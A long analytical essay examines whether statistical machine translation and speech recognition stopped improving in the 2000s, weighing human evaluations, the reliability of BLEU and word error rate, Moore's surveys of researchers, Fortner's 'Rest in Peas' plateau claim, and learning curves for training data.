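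Anonymous workers on low pay have a reason to click at random, so Graham and colleagues built a test into every batch of 100 translations. Ten were damaged copies of other items in the batch, with two words moved when workers were rating fluency, or a run of words deleted when they were rating adequacy. If a worker didn't rate the damaged copies significantly lower than the originals, the researchers threw out all of that worker's ratings. Between 40% and 50% of the workers failed. Each batch also repeated ten translations exactly, at least 40 items apart, and about 99% of the remaining workers gave the repeats the same average rating. Around 140,000 ratings remained, at a cost of about $30 per system.

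The average adequacy rating was 54.0 for the best systems of 2007 and 56.0 for those of 2012. Taken alone, a gain of 2.0 points in five years would look very much like a plateau. But the two sets of systems had translated different texts. To measure the difference in difficulty, the researchers ran one current system on both test sets and had workers rate that output too. Any difference between its two scores should come from the texts, since the system is the same:

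**gain = (best 2012 − best 2007) + (current system on 2007 texts − current system on 2012 texts)**

The current system scored 65.0 for adequacy on the 2007 texts and 56.7 on the 2012 texts, a drop of 8.3 points. Adding this drop to the uncorrected gain of 2.0 points gives a corrected gain of 10.3. For fluency, the same calculation gives 4.5 + 5.9 = 10.4. The BLEU gain was 2.1 points before correction and 13.5 after.

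| Language pair | Adequacy, uncorrected | Adequacy, corrected | Fluency, corrected | BLEU, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czech to English | +5.7 | +20.6 | +22.1 | +24.6 |
| German to English | +3.3 | +14.3 | +9.6 | +14.5 |
| English to Spanish | +4.7 | +11.8 | +12.4 | +15.7 |
| Spanish to English | −3.3 | +7.8 | +9.2 | +11.3 |
| French to English | −1.2 | +7.5 | +10.3 | +10.3 |
| English to French | +5.1 | +7.4 | +8.8 | +11.0 |
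| English to German | 0.0 | +2.9 | 0.0 | +7.5 |

Czech to English improved most, perhaps partly because it started from the lowest adequacy rating in 2007, 41.7. Judges saw hardly any improvement in English to German, although its BLEU score rose by 7.5 points. That gap is a reason to question whether BLEU measures what readers care about.

### How far to trust the correction

Four fifths of the adequacy gain comes from the correction, which depends on a single system. The corrected gain is the current system's 11.0-point lead over the best 2007 system on the 2007 texts, minus its 0.7-point lead over the best 2012 system on the 2012 texts. If the current system had some special advantage on the 2007 texts, the first lead would be too large, and so would the estimated progress.

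Such an advantage is quite possible, because the 2007 texts had been available for years and a system trained on a large collection of documents could have learned from them or from very similar ones. Graham and colleagues don't describe the system's training data, so this is only a suspicion, but some of the BLEU scores fit it. In Czech to English, the current system scored 52.3 on the 2007 texts, more than twice the 25.1 of that year's best system. On the 2012 texts it scored 25.0, compared with 22.4 for that year's best. The researchers offer another explanation, that harder texts hurt most in language pairs that are already difficult.

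The correction also depends heavily on the direction of translation. The adequacy correction is 11.0 points for German to English but 2.9 for English to German, and 8.7 for French to English but 2.3 for English to French. WMT used the same documents in all its languages, so texts that had become harder to translate in one direction should usually have become harder in the other. Different people judged the different output languages, and difficulty need not be symmetrical, but gaps this large suggest that the correction reflects more than the difficulty of the documents.

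If the 2012 texts were no easier than those of 2007, the uncorrected figures set a rough lower limit of 2.0 points on the true average gain in adequacy and 4.5 points on the gain in fluency. Czech to English, English to Spanish and English to French improved clearly even without the correction, but the whole gain for Spanish to English comes from it.

Because the judges didn't see the original sentence, they couldn't notice a mistake in the reference and may have favoured output whose wording resembled it. The fluency judges didn't see the reference either, so a smooth sentence with the wrong meaning could score well. Graham and colleagues warn against using fluency ratings alone, citing English to German, where the current system's output was rated slightly more fluent on the supposedly harder 2012 texts. But these weaknesses apply to the ratings for both years, and there is no obvious reason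 they would favour the later systems.

### Whether statistical translation stalled

Machine translation as a whole did not stall up to 2012. The evidence is strongest for Arabic, because the test documents were identical, the laboratories had deleted their copies, and BBN improved as fast after 2009 as before. The European evidence also suggests improvement, but the estimates range widely, from 0.4 to about 2 adequacy points a year. Progress on Chinese slowed after 2009 but did not stop. English to German came closest to a plateau. Over five years it had no measurable gain in fluency, and its small gain in adequacy comes entirely from the correction.

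A slowdown just before neural translation arrived, from about 2012 to 2015, is harder to establish. NIST released the secret test documents and their reference translations after the 2012 round, so they could not be used for another blind test, and the human ratings also end with the 2012 systems. The main hint from the earlier years is in Chinese, where the gain in the best score fell from 1.7 points in one year to about half a point a year. This evidence is weak because it covers one language pair and only three test dates, Google did not take part, and Arabic showed no such change over the same period. A convincing case would require scoring one team's statistical systems from successive years on a single test set. The WMT rounds of 2015 and 2016 can't replace such a series because they compared neural systems with statistical ones from the same year, and a neural system can score higher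 whether or not statistical systems have stopped improving.

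## Whether the scores measured real progress

A flawed metric can hide progress by missing improvements that people notice, or show false progress by rewarding changes that make no difference to them. It can also affect the direction of research if laboratories abandon ideas that don't raise the score. BLEU was fairly reliable for comparing similar statistical systems, which was mostly how researchers used it up to 2012. But it underrated other kinds of systems, including many later neural ones. Word error rate is less prone to that bias, but it counts every error equally, regardless of how much the word matters.

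### The first test of BLEU

Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002) proposed BLEU because human evaluation could take weeks or months, while developers needed to check the effect of daily changes. They tested it on 500 sentences of Chinese news, each translated into English by three commercial programs, a native English speaker, and a person who was a native speaker of neither language. Measured against two professional reference translations, the programs scored 5.3, 8.3 and 9.3, and the people scored 19.3 and 25.7. Ten native speakers of English and ten of Chinese then rated a sample of the translations from 1 to 5. The correlation between BLEU and the ratings was 0.99 for the English speakers and 0.96 for the Chinese speakers, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship.

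These correlations rest on only five data points, and two of them are human translators who scored far above every program. Any metric that separated human translators from the translation programs of 2002 would have produced a high correlation. But BLEU also tracked the English speakers' ratings across the three programs alone. The second program scored 3.0 BLEU points above the first, and the third scored 1.0 above the second, while the ratings rose by 0.33 and 0.11, or about 0.11 rating points per BLEU point in both cases.

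The same test shows that the level of a score means little by itself. The better human translator scored 25.7 against two reference translations and 34.7 against four. Google's Arabic system scored 51.3 in the 2005 NIST test, but on different texts, so the higher score doesn't show that it translated better than a person. Since even good human translations score far below 100, a BLEU curve that flattens at 50 could be close to its practical ceiling or far from it.

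### Systems that BLEU underrated

*Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research* (Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn, 2006) showed how many different outputs can receive the same BLEU score. One example has 18 words and punctuation marks and shares 10 two-word sequences with the reference translations. The other 7 joins between neighbouring words match nothing, so they divide the output into 8 blocks. These blocks can be arranged in 8 × 7 × … × 1 = 40,320 orders without breaking any matching sequence. One of these orders begins "which will he was, when taken" and scores as well as the original. For some sentences from a leading system of 2005, the number of orders exceeded 10⁷³.

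No real system shuffles its output at random, and the language model in a statistical system would reject most of these orders. The calculation therefore shows that BLEU could miss large differences in quality, but not that it did so in practice.

In the 2005 NIST Arabic test, the entry that human judges ranked first came only sixth by BLEU. The entry was only partly automatic, because English speakers had chosen among alternative machine translations of each phrase and edited the result. In the reference translation of one sentence, Iran's foreign minister "would boycott" a conference. The edited entry used "will not attend", while the system that BLEU ranked second left out the boycott. The two outputs shared similar numbers of word sequences with the references, but the judges gave the edited one 5 and 4 out of 5 for adequacy and the other 3 and 2.

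BLEU accounted for only 14% of the variation in the seven entries' adequacy ratings when the edited entry was included, and 87% when it was left out. The other six entries were phrase-based statistical systems trained on the same parallel texts, so BLEU tracked adequacy well as long as the systems resembled each other.

Callison-Burch and colleagues then compared Systran, a fully automatic commercial program that translated by hand-written rules, with two statistical systems on French proceedings of the European Parliament. They trained one statistical system on about 14 million words per language and the other on a sixty-fourth of that. They chose the smaller amount because it gave a BLEU score just above Systran's. Three judges rated 300 sentences from each system and gave Systran far higher ratings than its BLEU score suggested. The choice of text probably contributed to this gap, since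 the statistical systems had learned the typical wording of parliamentary translations and Systran had not.

The researchers concluded that BLEU was suitable for tracking changes to one system and for comparing systems that worked in similar ways, but not for comparing radically different methods. The gains in NIST's secret Arabic test fit the first use best, because they come from successive statistical systems built by the same laboratories. The European record is less reliable. *Tangled up in BLEU* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2020) cites a review by Ehud Reiter of how well BLEU correlated with human judgments of translation between English and German from 2006 to 2016. The correlation varied from year to year and was low for most of 2006 to 2012, possibly because strong rule-based systems received low BLEU scores. Anyone who followed only BLEU in those years could have underestimated the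 quality of the best translation available.

### What a gain of one or two points is worth

Researchers usually needed BLEU to make finer distinctions than between good and bad systems. Mathur and colleagues tested how well it did this, using the systems and human ratings from WMT 2019. They first removed outliers, meaning systems whose human ratings lay unusually far from the median. For English to German, removing two of the 22 systems lowered BLEU's correlation with the ratings from 0.97 to 0.81. For English to Kazakh, the correlation fell from 0.85 to 0.58. For Gujarati to English, however, it rose from 0.83 to 0.97, because BLEU had scored the outlier wrongly. Still, a few very bad systems can make a metric look better at distinguishing among the good ones than it is.

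They also compared 1,362 pairs of systems. When BLEU showed a statistically significant difference of up to 3 points, judges found no significant difference in more than half of the pairs. Even at 3 to 5 points, about a quarter of the pairs were of similar quality. When BLEU showed no significant difference, judges still rated one system above the other in half of the pairs. Most published gains were between 1 and 2 points, and judges confirmed improvements of that size only about half the time.

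These results can't be applied directly to the 2000s, because most of the systems were neural and came from different laboratories, whereas a typical paper of the 2000s compared two versions of one system. A non-significant difference in ratings can also be real but too small to detect. Still, the results suggest that the gain of more than seven points in Arabic between 2008 and 2012 is too large to dismiss as an artefact of the metric. The gain of about three points in Chinese is more doubtful, especially as NIST often used several reference translations, which may widen the differences between scores.

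Scoring details can change results by as much as a published advance. Marie, Fujita and Rubino (2021), in *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research*, rescored one Chinese-to-English system after splitting the text into words differently and standardizing the punctuation. Its BLEU score rose from 36.6 to 39.5, although the translation was the same. In another experiment, they replaced one sentence of a Japanese-to-English output with a single word repeated 10,000 times, and the score for the whole test set fell by 6.8 points.

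The human ratings used to test metrics are noisy too. *Measurement of Progress in Machine Translation* (Graham, Baldwin and colleagues, 2012) collects the agreement figures from WMT, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement between different judges fell from 0.44 in 2010 to 0.28 in 2012. Judges who saw the same pair of translations twice agreed with themselves at only 0.46 in 2012. Some of the disagreement between BLEU and people may therefore be the judges' error. The same group later tried to fix this by collecting slider ratings for the best systems of 2007 and 2012.

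### Neural systems against statistical ones

The change from statistical to neural translation required the kind of comparison that Callison-Burch and his co-authors had advised against. In *Empirical evaluation of NMT and PBSMT quality for large-scale translation production* (2017), Shterionov, Nagle and colleagues tested both methods at KantanMT, which sells custom translation systems. For each of five language pairs, they trained a phrase-based and a neural system on the same legal, medical or technical texts, limiting the neural system's training to four days. Three translation students per pair, all native speakers of the target language, then compared 200 translations from each system side by side, in random order and with the English source in view. The table gives the results from the longer version of the study, *Human versus automatic quality evaluation of NMT and PBSMT* (Shterionov,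 Superbo and colleagues, 2018). The judges rated the remaining translations equal.

| From English to | BLEU, statistical | BLEU, neural | Judges preferred statistical | Judges preferred neural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 53.1 | 47.5 | 33% | 51% |
| Spanish | 54.8 | 49.2 | 28% | 62% |
| Italian | 57.0 | 42.0 | 21% | 41% |
| Japanese | 63.3 | 40.6 | 21% | 59% |
| Chinese | 45.4 | 39.4 | 24% | 39% |

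The statistical system had the higher BLEU score in all five language pairs, but the judges preferred the neural system in every one. In Japanese, the neural system was almost 23 BLEU points behind, yet judges preferred it nearly three times as often. Among individual sentences on which all three judges agreed, the preferred translation had the lower BLEU score 49% of the time when it was neural, but only 12% of the time when it was statistical. If BLEU's errors were only random, the two rates should be similar.

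One German sentence suggests where the bias came from. In the English source, a ministry must analyse each dossier. The statistical output repeated ten consecutive words of the reference and scored 55.8, while the neural output shared no two-word sequence with it and scored 3.2. All three judges preferred the neural version. The ten words include the minister's "Dienststellen" (offices), which the English doesn't mention, so the statistical system had probably learned the whole phrase from similar official documents. A phrase-based system reuses such stored sequences, and the matches raise its BLEU score. KantanMT also tuned the weights of its statistical systems by the standard procedure, which usually optimises for BLEU.

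The study has weaknesses. Most of its authors worked for the company, and the judges were students. The preference for neural output in Italian was 56% in the first version and 41% in the second. Judges can also prefer smooth sentences that hide mistakes. Translators correcting the output worked faster on average with neural text in German, Italian and Japanese, but faster with statistical text in Spanish and Chinese. However, the study tested the two methods on different sentences.

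*The Helsinki Neural Machine Translation System* (2017) describes a smaller test with the same conclusion. Editors corrected statistical and neural translations of 68 sentences with as few changes as possible, and the researchers used the corrected versions as new references. The results suggested that BLEU with one ordinary reference underestimated the neural system. However, the researchers had kept only sentences whose statistical translation was already close to the original reference. Scoring against that reference could hardly have underrated the statistical system on those sentences, so the selection favoured the result they found.

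Any bias BLEU had in comparing neural systems with older ones worked against the neural systems. A jump in BLEU when neural systems arrived is therefore unlikely to be an artefact of the metric, and may understate the improvement that readers saw.

### Word error rate and understanding

BLEU's bias arises because a sentence has many correct translations. Papineni and his co-authors modelled BLEU on WER but changed it to allow for legitimate differences in word choice and order. Speech recognition hardly has this problem, because a recording normally has one correct transcript. A recognizer that gets every word right has a WER of 0%, whether it is neural or a GMM-HMM. Comparing the two kinds of recognizer is therefore safer than making the equivalent comparison in translation.

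However, a lower WER doesn't always mean that a listener or a computer would understand more. Suppose a caller says "uh I want to fly to Boston on um Friday", which is ten words. One recognizer replaces "Boston" with "Austin" and gets everything else right, for a WER of 10%. Another drops "uh", "um" and the first "to", for a WER of 30%. Only the first recognizer, which has the lower WER, would send the caller to the wrong city. Scoring rules can exclude hesitations, but then each recognizer has one error in eight words, for a WER of 12.5%.

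An error of this kind would distort the yearly record only if the mix of mistakes changed over time, for instance if recognizers improved mainly on short, frequent words that carry little meaning. The fall in WER between 2000 and 2004 shows that recognizers got more words right, but not how much more useful their transcripts became.

### Tuning to the score

Researchers in both fields had an incentive to make small, safe changes. A laboratory with a phrase-based translation system could add a new component as one more weighted factor, retune all the weights to raise BLEU, and compare the result with its own system without the component. If the component was useless, the tuning could set its weight near zero, so little was lost. If it helped slightly, the laboratory had a result to publish. A researcher who built a new kind of system had no such protection and had to compete with a baseline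 that others had tuned for years. Ideas that fixed rare but serious errors also did badly, because BLEU gives "not" no more weight than "the", even though losing "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning.

Some evidence suggests that reliance on BLEU affected translation research. Callison-Burch and his co-authors suggested that some earlier projects on grammar and on words with several meanings, which had failed to raise BLEU scores, might deserve re-evaluation by human judges. Marie and colleagues examined 769 translation papers from 2010 to 2020 and found that 98.8% used BLEU and 74.3% used nothing else. They also quote a conference reviewer who was "rather suspicious" of a paper because it reported a different metric and no BLEU scores.

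The clearest evidence that tuning on standard BLEU can favour the worse system comes from the neural period. *Human-Paraphrased References Improve Neural Machine Translation* (2020) compares two versions of an English-to-German system, one tuned on BLEU with standard references and the other on BLEU with references that people had reworded. The version tuned with standard references scored higher on standard BLEU, 45.0 against 39.8, but human raters gave it a lower quality score, 4.27 against 4.72.

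Gains over a laboratory's own baseline also may not mean the field is progressing, because ten laboratories can each report a one-point gain over a similar baseline without the best system improving. Graham and her co-authors point to a 2009 study of information retrieval that questioned whether the field's published gains had added up to long-term improvement. Translation papers before 2015 rarely copied scores from earlier work, so laboratories probably ran most of their baselines themselves. But the secret NIST test shows that the gains did add up in Arabic, at least.

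The timing also counts against blaming poor evaluation for a stall, because evaluation became less careful while neural translation was improving quickly. Marie and his co-authors found that in the early 2010s, up to 65% of papers a year tested statistical significance, and that this share fell sharply after 2016. By 2019 and 2020, nearly 40% of papers copied scores from earlier work.

### What common metrics made possible

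A cheap metric lets a laboratory test many ideas and lets outsiders check a claim without hiring judges. *Scalable Machine Translation in Memory Constrained Environments* (2016) gives both reasons for using automatic metrics, provided that the systems share training and test data. *Quality expectations of machine translation* (2018) covers both the criticism of BLEU and later studies that found a very high correlation with human judgments.

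Neural translation's gains were also large enough for researchers to notice them in BLEU scores, even though the metric may have favoured the older statistical method. Shterionov and colleagues list several studies in which the neural system had the higher score. A later analysis of English-to-German translations from a 2015 competition on translating talks found that a neural system had a higher BLEU score and fewer errors than all four statistical systems. In a 2016 comparison on United Nations documents, neural systems led in all but three of 30 language directions.

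WMT also kept human judgment as its official measure, which limited the effect of bias in automatic metrics. *Fine-grained human evaluation of neural versus phrase-based machine translation* (2017) reports that in 2016 judges rated neural systems significantly better than phrase-based ones in 8 of the 9 language directions that had neural entries. Human judgment remained useful after neural systems took over. *On The Evaluation of Machine Translation Systems Trained With Back-Translation* (2019) reports that the system that judges ranked first came only sixth by BLEU in 2018 and eighth in 2019.

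## What researchers and commentators said at the time

Many speech researchers grew more pessimistic in the 2000s, including in years when the error rates of the best systems were falling. Drawing on three surveys over twelve years, Moore concluded in *Progress and prospects for speech technology* (2011) that researchers saw progress as slow and the future as generally no nearer than before. Such testimony is good evidence of what people believed and expected, but it can't show whether recognizers had stopped improving, because opinions also depend on funding, sales and how much people had hoped for.

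### Moore's surveys of speech researchers

Roger Moore, a speech researcher at the University of Sheffield, surveyed attendees of a specialist workshop in 1997, 2003 and 2009. In 1997 he handed out a sheet with twelve statements about the future and asked for the year each would come true, or an X for "never". Later surveys repeated these statements and added others. *Results from a Survey of Attendees at ASRU 1997 and 2003* (Moore, 2005) reports that the workshop had 180 attendees in 1997 and 222 in 2003, and that just under half replied each time. The 2009 survey ran online and drew 127 responses. *Progress and Prospects for Spoken Language Technology* (Moore and Marxer, 2016) gives the median dates from these three surveys and from a fourth in 2015, which had 61 respondents.

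| Statement | 1997 | 2003 | 2009 | 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than half of new PCs have dictation | 2000 | 2010 | 2015 | 2016 |
| Most automated telephone services accept speech | 2002 | 2008 | 2015 | 2018 |
| Courts and parliaments use automatic transcription | 2020 | 2020 | 2030 | 2030 |
| Recognizers are as accurate as the average human transcriber | 2020 | 2030 | 2035 | 2030 |
| A caller can talk to a machine for ten minutes without noticing | 2050 | 2050 | 2050 | 2035 |
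| All twelve original statements | 2010 | 2020 | 2028 | 2025 |

The typical wait forecast for the twelve events grew from 13 years in 1997 to 17 in 2003 and 19 in 2009. For human-level accuracy, it went from 23 years to 27 and then 26. If the early forecasts had been right on average, the median dates would have stayed the same and the wait would have shortened by six years per survey. The date for the unnoticed machine caller did stay at 2050, but this may partly reflect a preference for round numbers, since answers clustered at 2050 in every survey.

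Moore missed most of this shift in his first analysis because he used means. The mean date for the twelve events was 2056 in 1997 and 2055 in 2003, and he concluded that people had become neither more optimistic nor more pessimistic. The mean for human-level accuracy moved earlier, from 2046 to 2039, while the median moved ten years later. One respondent in 2003 answered 3827, which alone would raise the mean of about 85 dates by some 20 years. The means also seem to leave out the people who answered "never", whose share for this statement rose from 9% to 19%. The medians are therefore a better guide to what the typical respondent thought.

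Recognizers were still improving as forecasts grew more pessimistic. On the same recordings, Cambridge's 2002 system made roughly a quarter fewer errors than its 1998 system, but the median date for human-level accuracy slipped by ten years between the 1997 and 2003 surveys. Expectations in 1997 were probably unusually high, because Dragon and IBM had just released the first dictation programs for continuous speech. The dot-com crash and the collapse of Lernout & Hauspie, a large speech technology company, came before the 2003 survey. Most of the survey statements were also about what people would buy or use. The predicted date for routine airline booking by voice slipped from 2007 to 2022, and some respondents in 2015 thought it less likely because websites did the job better.

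Moore also suspected that people predict a hard goal will take the same number of years to reach, no matter when they are asked. One respondent in 1997 answered every statement with "in 10 years" and added that this answer had been valid 25 years earlier and would remain valid for the next 25.

Attendees discussed the 1997 results at the workshop but agreed not to publish them, fearing that they would discourage funding agencies. The results only appeared in 2005. More researchers may therefore have had doubts than the optimistic public statements of the late 1990s suggest.

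### Objections to the standard method

Some researchers thought the field's way of judging new ideas was holding it back. Bourlard (1995), in *Towards increasing speech recognition error rates*, argued that pursuing only methods that reduce word error rate often suppressed innovation. Laboratories had tuned the leading approach for years, until it reached what he called a local minimum, where no small change would help much but a very different design might do better. Almost any sufficiently new approach would at first perform worse than the tuned system, so a laboratory that dropped every idea that raised the error rate would never find out which ones could eventually do better. Bourlard said that some successful improvements had begun with higher error rates, in one case 130%.

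Hynek Hermansky and Nelson Morgan joined Bourlard in a journal paper with the same title (Bourlard, Hermansky and Morgan, 1996). Their warning could explain how progress might slow even if better methods were within reach, since a good new idea can raise the error rate at first and be dropped for that reason. But bad ideas also raise the error rate, so a laboratory that tolerated such increases would need another way to decide which ideas deserved more time. Sponsors who compared systems by their yearly scores had little reason to wait.

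Bourlard, Hermansky and Morgan were still making a similar case ten years later, though without claiming that progress had stopped. Their paper *Pushing the Envelope—Aside* (Morgan, Zhu and colleagues, 2005) says that the best recognizers "continue to improve" but remain inadequate for many tasks. It mainly criticizes the acoustic part of these systems, which had worked in essentially the same way for decades, by computing a single feature vector from each short window of sound.

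Practitioners had similar complaints in 2013, after neural networks had begun to take over. In *Ouch*, named after the project "Outing Unfortunate Characteristics of HMMs", Cohen and Wegmann (2013) called recognition based on hidden Markov models (HMMs) "maddeningly brittle". They had interviewed 85 people in the speech and language industry about it, starting with people they knew and asking each one whom else to call. Most interviewees worked in research or development. The failures they named most often were in the handling of natural language and the acoustic models, followed by a lack of robustness. The interviewees had tried almost everything to fix the technology. Many had tried correcting the pronunciation dictionary and generally found it a waste of time.

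These interviews are weaker evidence than Moore's surveys of how common such views were. The interviewers built their sample from their own contacts, and questions about failures tend to produce lists of failures. Cohen also said the team hoped to find evidence that would persuade the US government to pay for more speech research. Still, the answers show that experienced people distrusted the technology for reasons that an average error rate can hide, such as how badly it failed when the room or the microphone changed.

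### Fortner's obituary for speech recognition

The writer Robert Fortner made the best-known public claim of a plateau in *Rest in Peas* (2010). He wrote that the accuracy of speech recognition had "flat-lined in 2001" at 80%, compared with up to 98% for people. More data and computing power had made no difference, he wrote, and the approach of the previous two decades had reached a dead end. He also argued that people had expected speech recognition to lead to artificial intelligence, and that its failure cast doubt on whether intelligent machines would arrive soon.

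Fortner's main evidence was NIST's chart of benchmark results. The 80% figure fits Cambridge's official Switchboard scores for 2000 and 2002, but the 2002 recordings were harder, and on identical recordings the best systems were still improving in 2004. Fortner also wrote that NIST last tested conversational speech in 2002, although the tests continued until October 2004. He was also inconsistent about the date, writing near the end of the essay that accuracy had peaked in 1999.

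For the years after the tests ended, Fortner relied on a 2006 check at Carnegie Mellon University, which he said had found no change. He gave no figures and didn't say which recordings or systems the researchers had used, so his claim, though it may be true, can't substitute for benchmark results from those years.

Fortner wrote that a group of prominent researchers had acknowledged that it was "not possible to predict and collect separate data" for every type of speech. The quotation comes from Baker, Deng and colleagues (2009), *Research Developments and Directions in Speech Recognition and Understanding, Part 1*, where it introduces a proposal for systems that could learn a new accent or topic from a few examples, as people do. In the same article, they called more task-relevant training data the "single simplest, best way" to improve a recognizer on a given task, and said that performance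 consistently improved when such data became available. This contradicts Fortner's claim that adding data made no difference. The article does support a narrower criticism, that data collected for one kind of speech didn't prepare a recognizer for all the others.

Fortner also discussed other language technologies. Ted Briscoe of Cambridge said that automatic parsers, which work out the grammar of a sentence, were right about 80% of the time on unrestricted text. In 2005, Microsoft shelved MindNet, a program that tried to learn word meanings from dictionaries. These examples show that teaching computers grammar and meaning was also hard, but they don't show when speech recognition stopped improving.

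The claim spread quickly. The programmer Jeff Atwood repeated it in Coding Horror's *Whatever Happened to Voice Recognition?* and added tests of his own, such as a spoken search for "balloon boy" that returned results for "blue boy". But he also included an example of improvement. In 2004, Mike Bliss dictated a poem to his computer, which turned "it tries to understand" into "it tries to oven". When he repeated the experiment in 2008, after five minutes of training the software on his voice, it got all but two words right. This is weak evidence against the claim that dictation had been stuck since 2001, because it comes from one poem and the voice training may explain part of the difference.

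People in the industry mostly replied that Fortner had confused different tasks. Jeff Foley of Nuance, which sold the Dragon dictation software, made this point in a comment that the user kmaclean (2010) reposted on the VoxForge forum. Foley wrote that dictation by a single speaker into a close microphone was far more accurate than 80%, while transcribing a conversation was a different problem that other technologies were "still tackling". The objection was fair, because Fortner moved from dictation products to the much lower scores for telephone conversations without saying so, but it left his claim about conversation largely unanswered. Foley also defended hidden Markov models as the idea that had made Dragon's software possible. Two months earlier, *Why has (reasonably accurate) Automatic Speech Recognition been so hard to achieve?* (2010), a paper partly funded by Nuance, had examined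 how real speech departs from those models' assumptions.

Roberto Pieraccini, chief technology officer of SpeechCycle, disputed Fortner's account of the funding. In Speech Technology's *Why We Don't Have HAL 9000...Yet*, he agreed that DARPA had cut some programmes in 2001, mainly for spoken dialogue systems. But he said that funders' priorities had changed after the September 11 attacks, and that much of their attention had moved to GALE, which processed speech and text in several languages. If he was right, a line of research could have lost funding while its accuracy was still improving. Pieraccini also said that well-tuned commercial systems exceeded 90% accuracy on average. He didn't cite the telephone results from 2002 to 2004, which would have been the most direct rebuttal.

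### What people expected to help

Many of these researchers expected the standard methods to end, but they disagreed about what should come next. In 2003, Moore began asking when most recognizers would have completely abandoned hidden Markov models. The median answer was 2040, and 41% said never. By 2009, the median was 2033 and 29% said never. For n-gram language models, the median moved from 2100 to 2045. Researchers expected both methods to end sooner, even though they had moved most milestones to later dates over the same six years. Moore didn't ask what would replace these methods.

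Baker and colleagues made the most explicit case for more data, and proposed using the Internet to collect recordings and transcripts. But they didn't expect data alone to be enough. Their task was to find directions that could lead to "major paradigm shifts", and several of their proposals would have made recognizers less dependent on large labelled collections. Others wanted to use more knowledge of language or speech. King, McDermott and colleagues (2007) complained that mainstream recognizers made almost no use of what scientists knew about how people produce speech. Fortner went further and suggested that a computer might need artificial intelligence before it could recognize speech at a human level.

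Neural networks had supporters too. Morgan, who co-wrote the 1996 warning, used a neural network for the acoustic model of a broadcast news recognizer, which he, Ellis and colleagues describe in *Reducing errors by increasing the error rate*. But the 2009 article he wrote with Baker, Li Deng and others mentions neural networks only in its review of past techniques, not among its six proposed research programmes. Three years later, Deng co-wrote a paper by four research groups on deep neural networks for speech recognition. Even researchers close to the eventual solution had not singled it out in the 2009 plan. Pieraccini made a vaguer forecast that turned out fairly well. He expected "some smart kid from a university somewhere" to find a better recipe.

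The speakers in the 2013 OUCH presentation didn't regard neural networks as a complete solution. One of them noted that the field had given up on neural networks twenty years earlier and had since returned to them. Cohen still urged the audience to think more about new models and less about data. An audience member objected that everyone knew the model was wrong, but attempts to remove its false assumptions had usually made recognition worse. Asked what the right model was, Cohen said he didn't know.

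By 2015, the median date respondents predicted for human-level accuracy had moved forward to 2030, and only 9% thought that most recognizers would always use hidden Markov models. Moore and Marxer suggest that the launch of Apple's assistant Siri in 2011 and the growing impact of deep learning had raised confidence.

Comparable statements from translation researchers are much scarcer. Moore asked his respondents when translating telephones would let people talk without a common language. The median answer was 2030 in the 2003 survey, 2040 in 2009 and 2035 in 2015. But the respondents were speech researchers, and such a telephone needs good speech recognition as well as good translation, so their answers don't show what they thought of translation alone. The closest counterpart to Bourlard's warning came in 2006, when Callison-Burch and his co-authors argued for re-examining projects that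 had been judged failures by their BLEU scores. They were criticizing how researchers judged new ideas, not claiming that translation had stopped improving.

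## Experiments on what more training data bought

Fortner and Baker's group disagreed about whether more training data improved speech recognition. Several groups measured the effect by training the same system on increasing amounts of data and plotting its performance against the amount used, which gives a learning curve. Both GMM-HMM recognizers and phrase-based translation systems were still improving at the largest sizes tested, but each doubling of the data brought only a small gain, so further progress through data alone was becoming extremely expensive.

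### The cost of a constant gain

Many of the curves were roughly log-linear, meaning that every doubling of the data added about the same number of points:

**S(n) = S₁ + g × log₂(n)**

If each doubling of the training data adds half a BLEU point to a translation system's score, five more points take ten doublings, or 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times the data. A laboratory with a million sentence pairs would need about a billion, and another five points would take about a trillion.

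If each doubling of the data adds half a point, yearly progress depends on how fast the data grow. A laboratory that doubles its collection every year gains half a point every year. One that starts with 10 million words and adds another 10 million each year gains 0.5 points in the first year, 0.29 in the second and only 0.07 in the tenth. Its scores would seem to level off, even though each doubling would still add half a point.

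No log-linear curve can continue forever, because an error rate can't fall below zero. A power law with a floor avoids this problem:

**E(n) = E₀ + a × n^(−b)**

E₀ is the floor, the error that would remain with unlimited data. The rest of the error starts at a and shrinks by the same fraction each time the data doubles, and a larger b makes it shrink faster. The invented error rates below follow a log-linear curve, a power law with a floor of 10%, and a power law with no floor.

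| Amount of data | 30 − 1.8 × log₂(n) | 10 + 20 × n^(−0.152) | 30 × n^(−0.097) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0% | 30.0% | 30.0% |
| 2 | 28.2% | 28.0% | 28.0% |
| 4 | 26.4% | 26.2% | 26.2% |
| 8 | 24.6% | 24.6% | 24.5% |
| 1,024 | 12.0% | 17.0% | 15.3% |
| 1,048,576 | −6.0% | 12.4% | 7.8% |

The three curves stay within about 0.2 points of each other up to eight times the original data, a difference that ordinary variation between training runs could easily hide. They are up to five points apart at 1,024 times the data, and at a million times the data, the log-linear curve gives an impossible result. A researcher who had measured only the first four sizes could not tell whether the method's error rate would level off at 10%.

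### Moore's estimate for speech

In *A Comparison of the Data Requirements of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2003), Moore estimated how much speech a recognizer would need to match a human listener. He used results from Lamel, Gauvain and Adda, who had trained a broadcast news recognizer on transcripts produced by another recognizer. They used these transcripts unfiltered in one series and filtered them using closed captions or existing transcripts in the other.

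| WER (training speech) | Smallest set | Second | Third | Fourth | Largest set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 26.4% (8 hours) | 25.2% (17 hours) | 24.3% (28 hours) | 22.4% (76 hours) | 21.0% (140 hours) |
| Filtered | 25.7% (6 hours) | 23.7% (13 hours) | 22.5% (21 hours) | 21.1% (57 hours) | 19.9% (108 hours) |

Between the smallest and largest training sets, the error rate fell by about 1.3 points per doubling of the data without filtering and 1.4 points with it. Each filtered set was about a quarter smaller than its unfiltered counterpart, but its error rate was 0.7 to 1.8 points lower. Cleaner transcripts therefore reduced errors at every size but hardly changed the improvement from doubling the data.

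Moore extended both lines and found that an error rate near zero would take between 3 million and 10 million hours of speech. Later results from the same group, some with accurate transcripts, gave 600,000 to 800,000 hours. He estimated, from studies of young children and a rough guess about adults, that a person hears about 10,000 hours of speech by age ten and 150,000 by age 80. The recognizer would therefore need between 4 and 70 human lifetimes of speech. With a ten-year-old's 10,000 hours, its error rate would still be between 10% and 20%.

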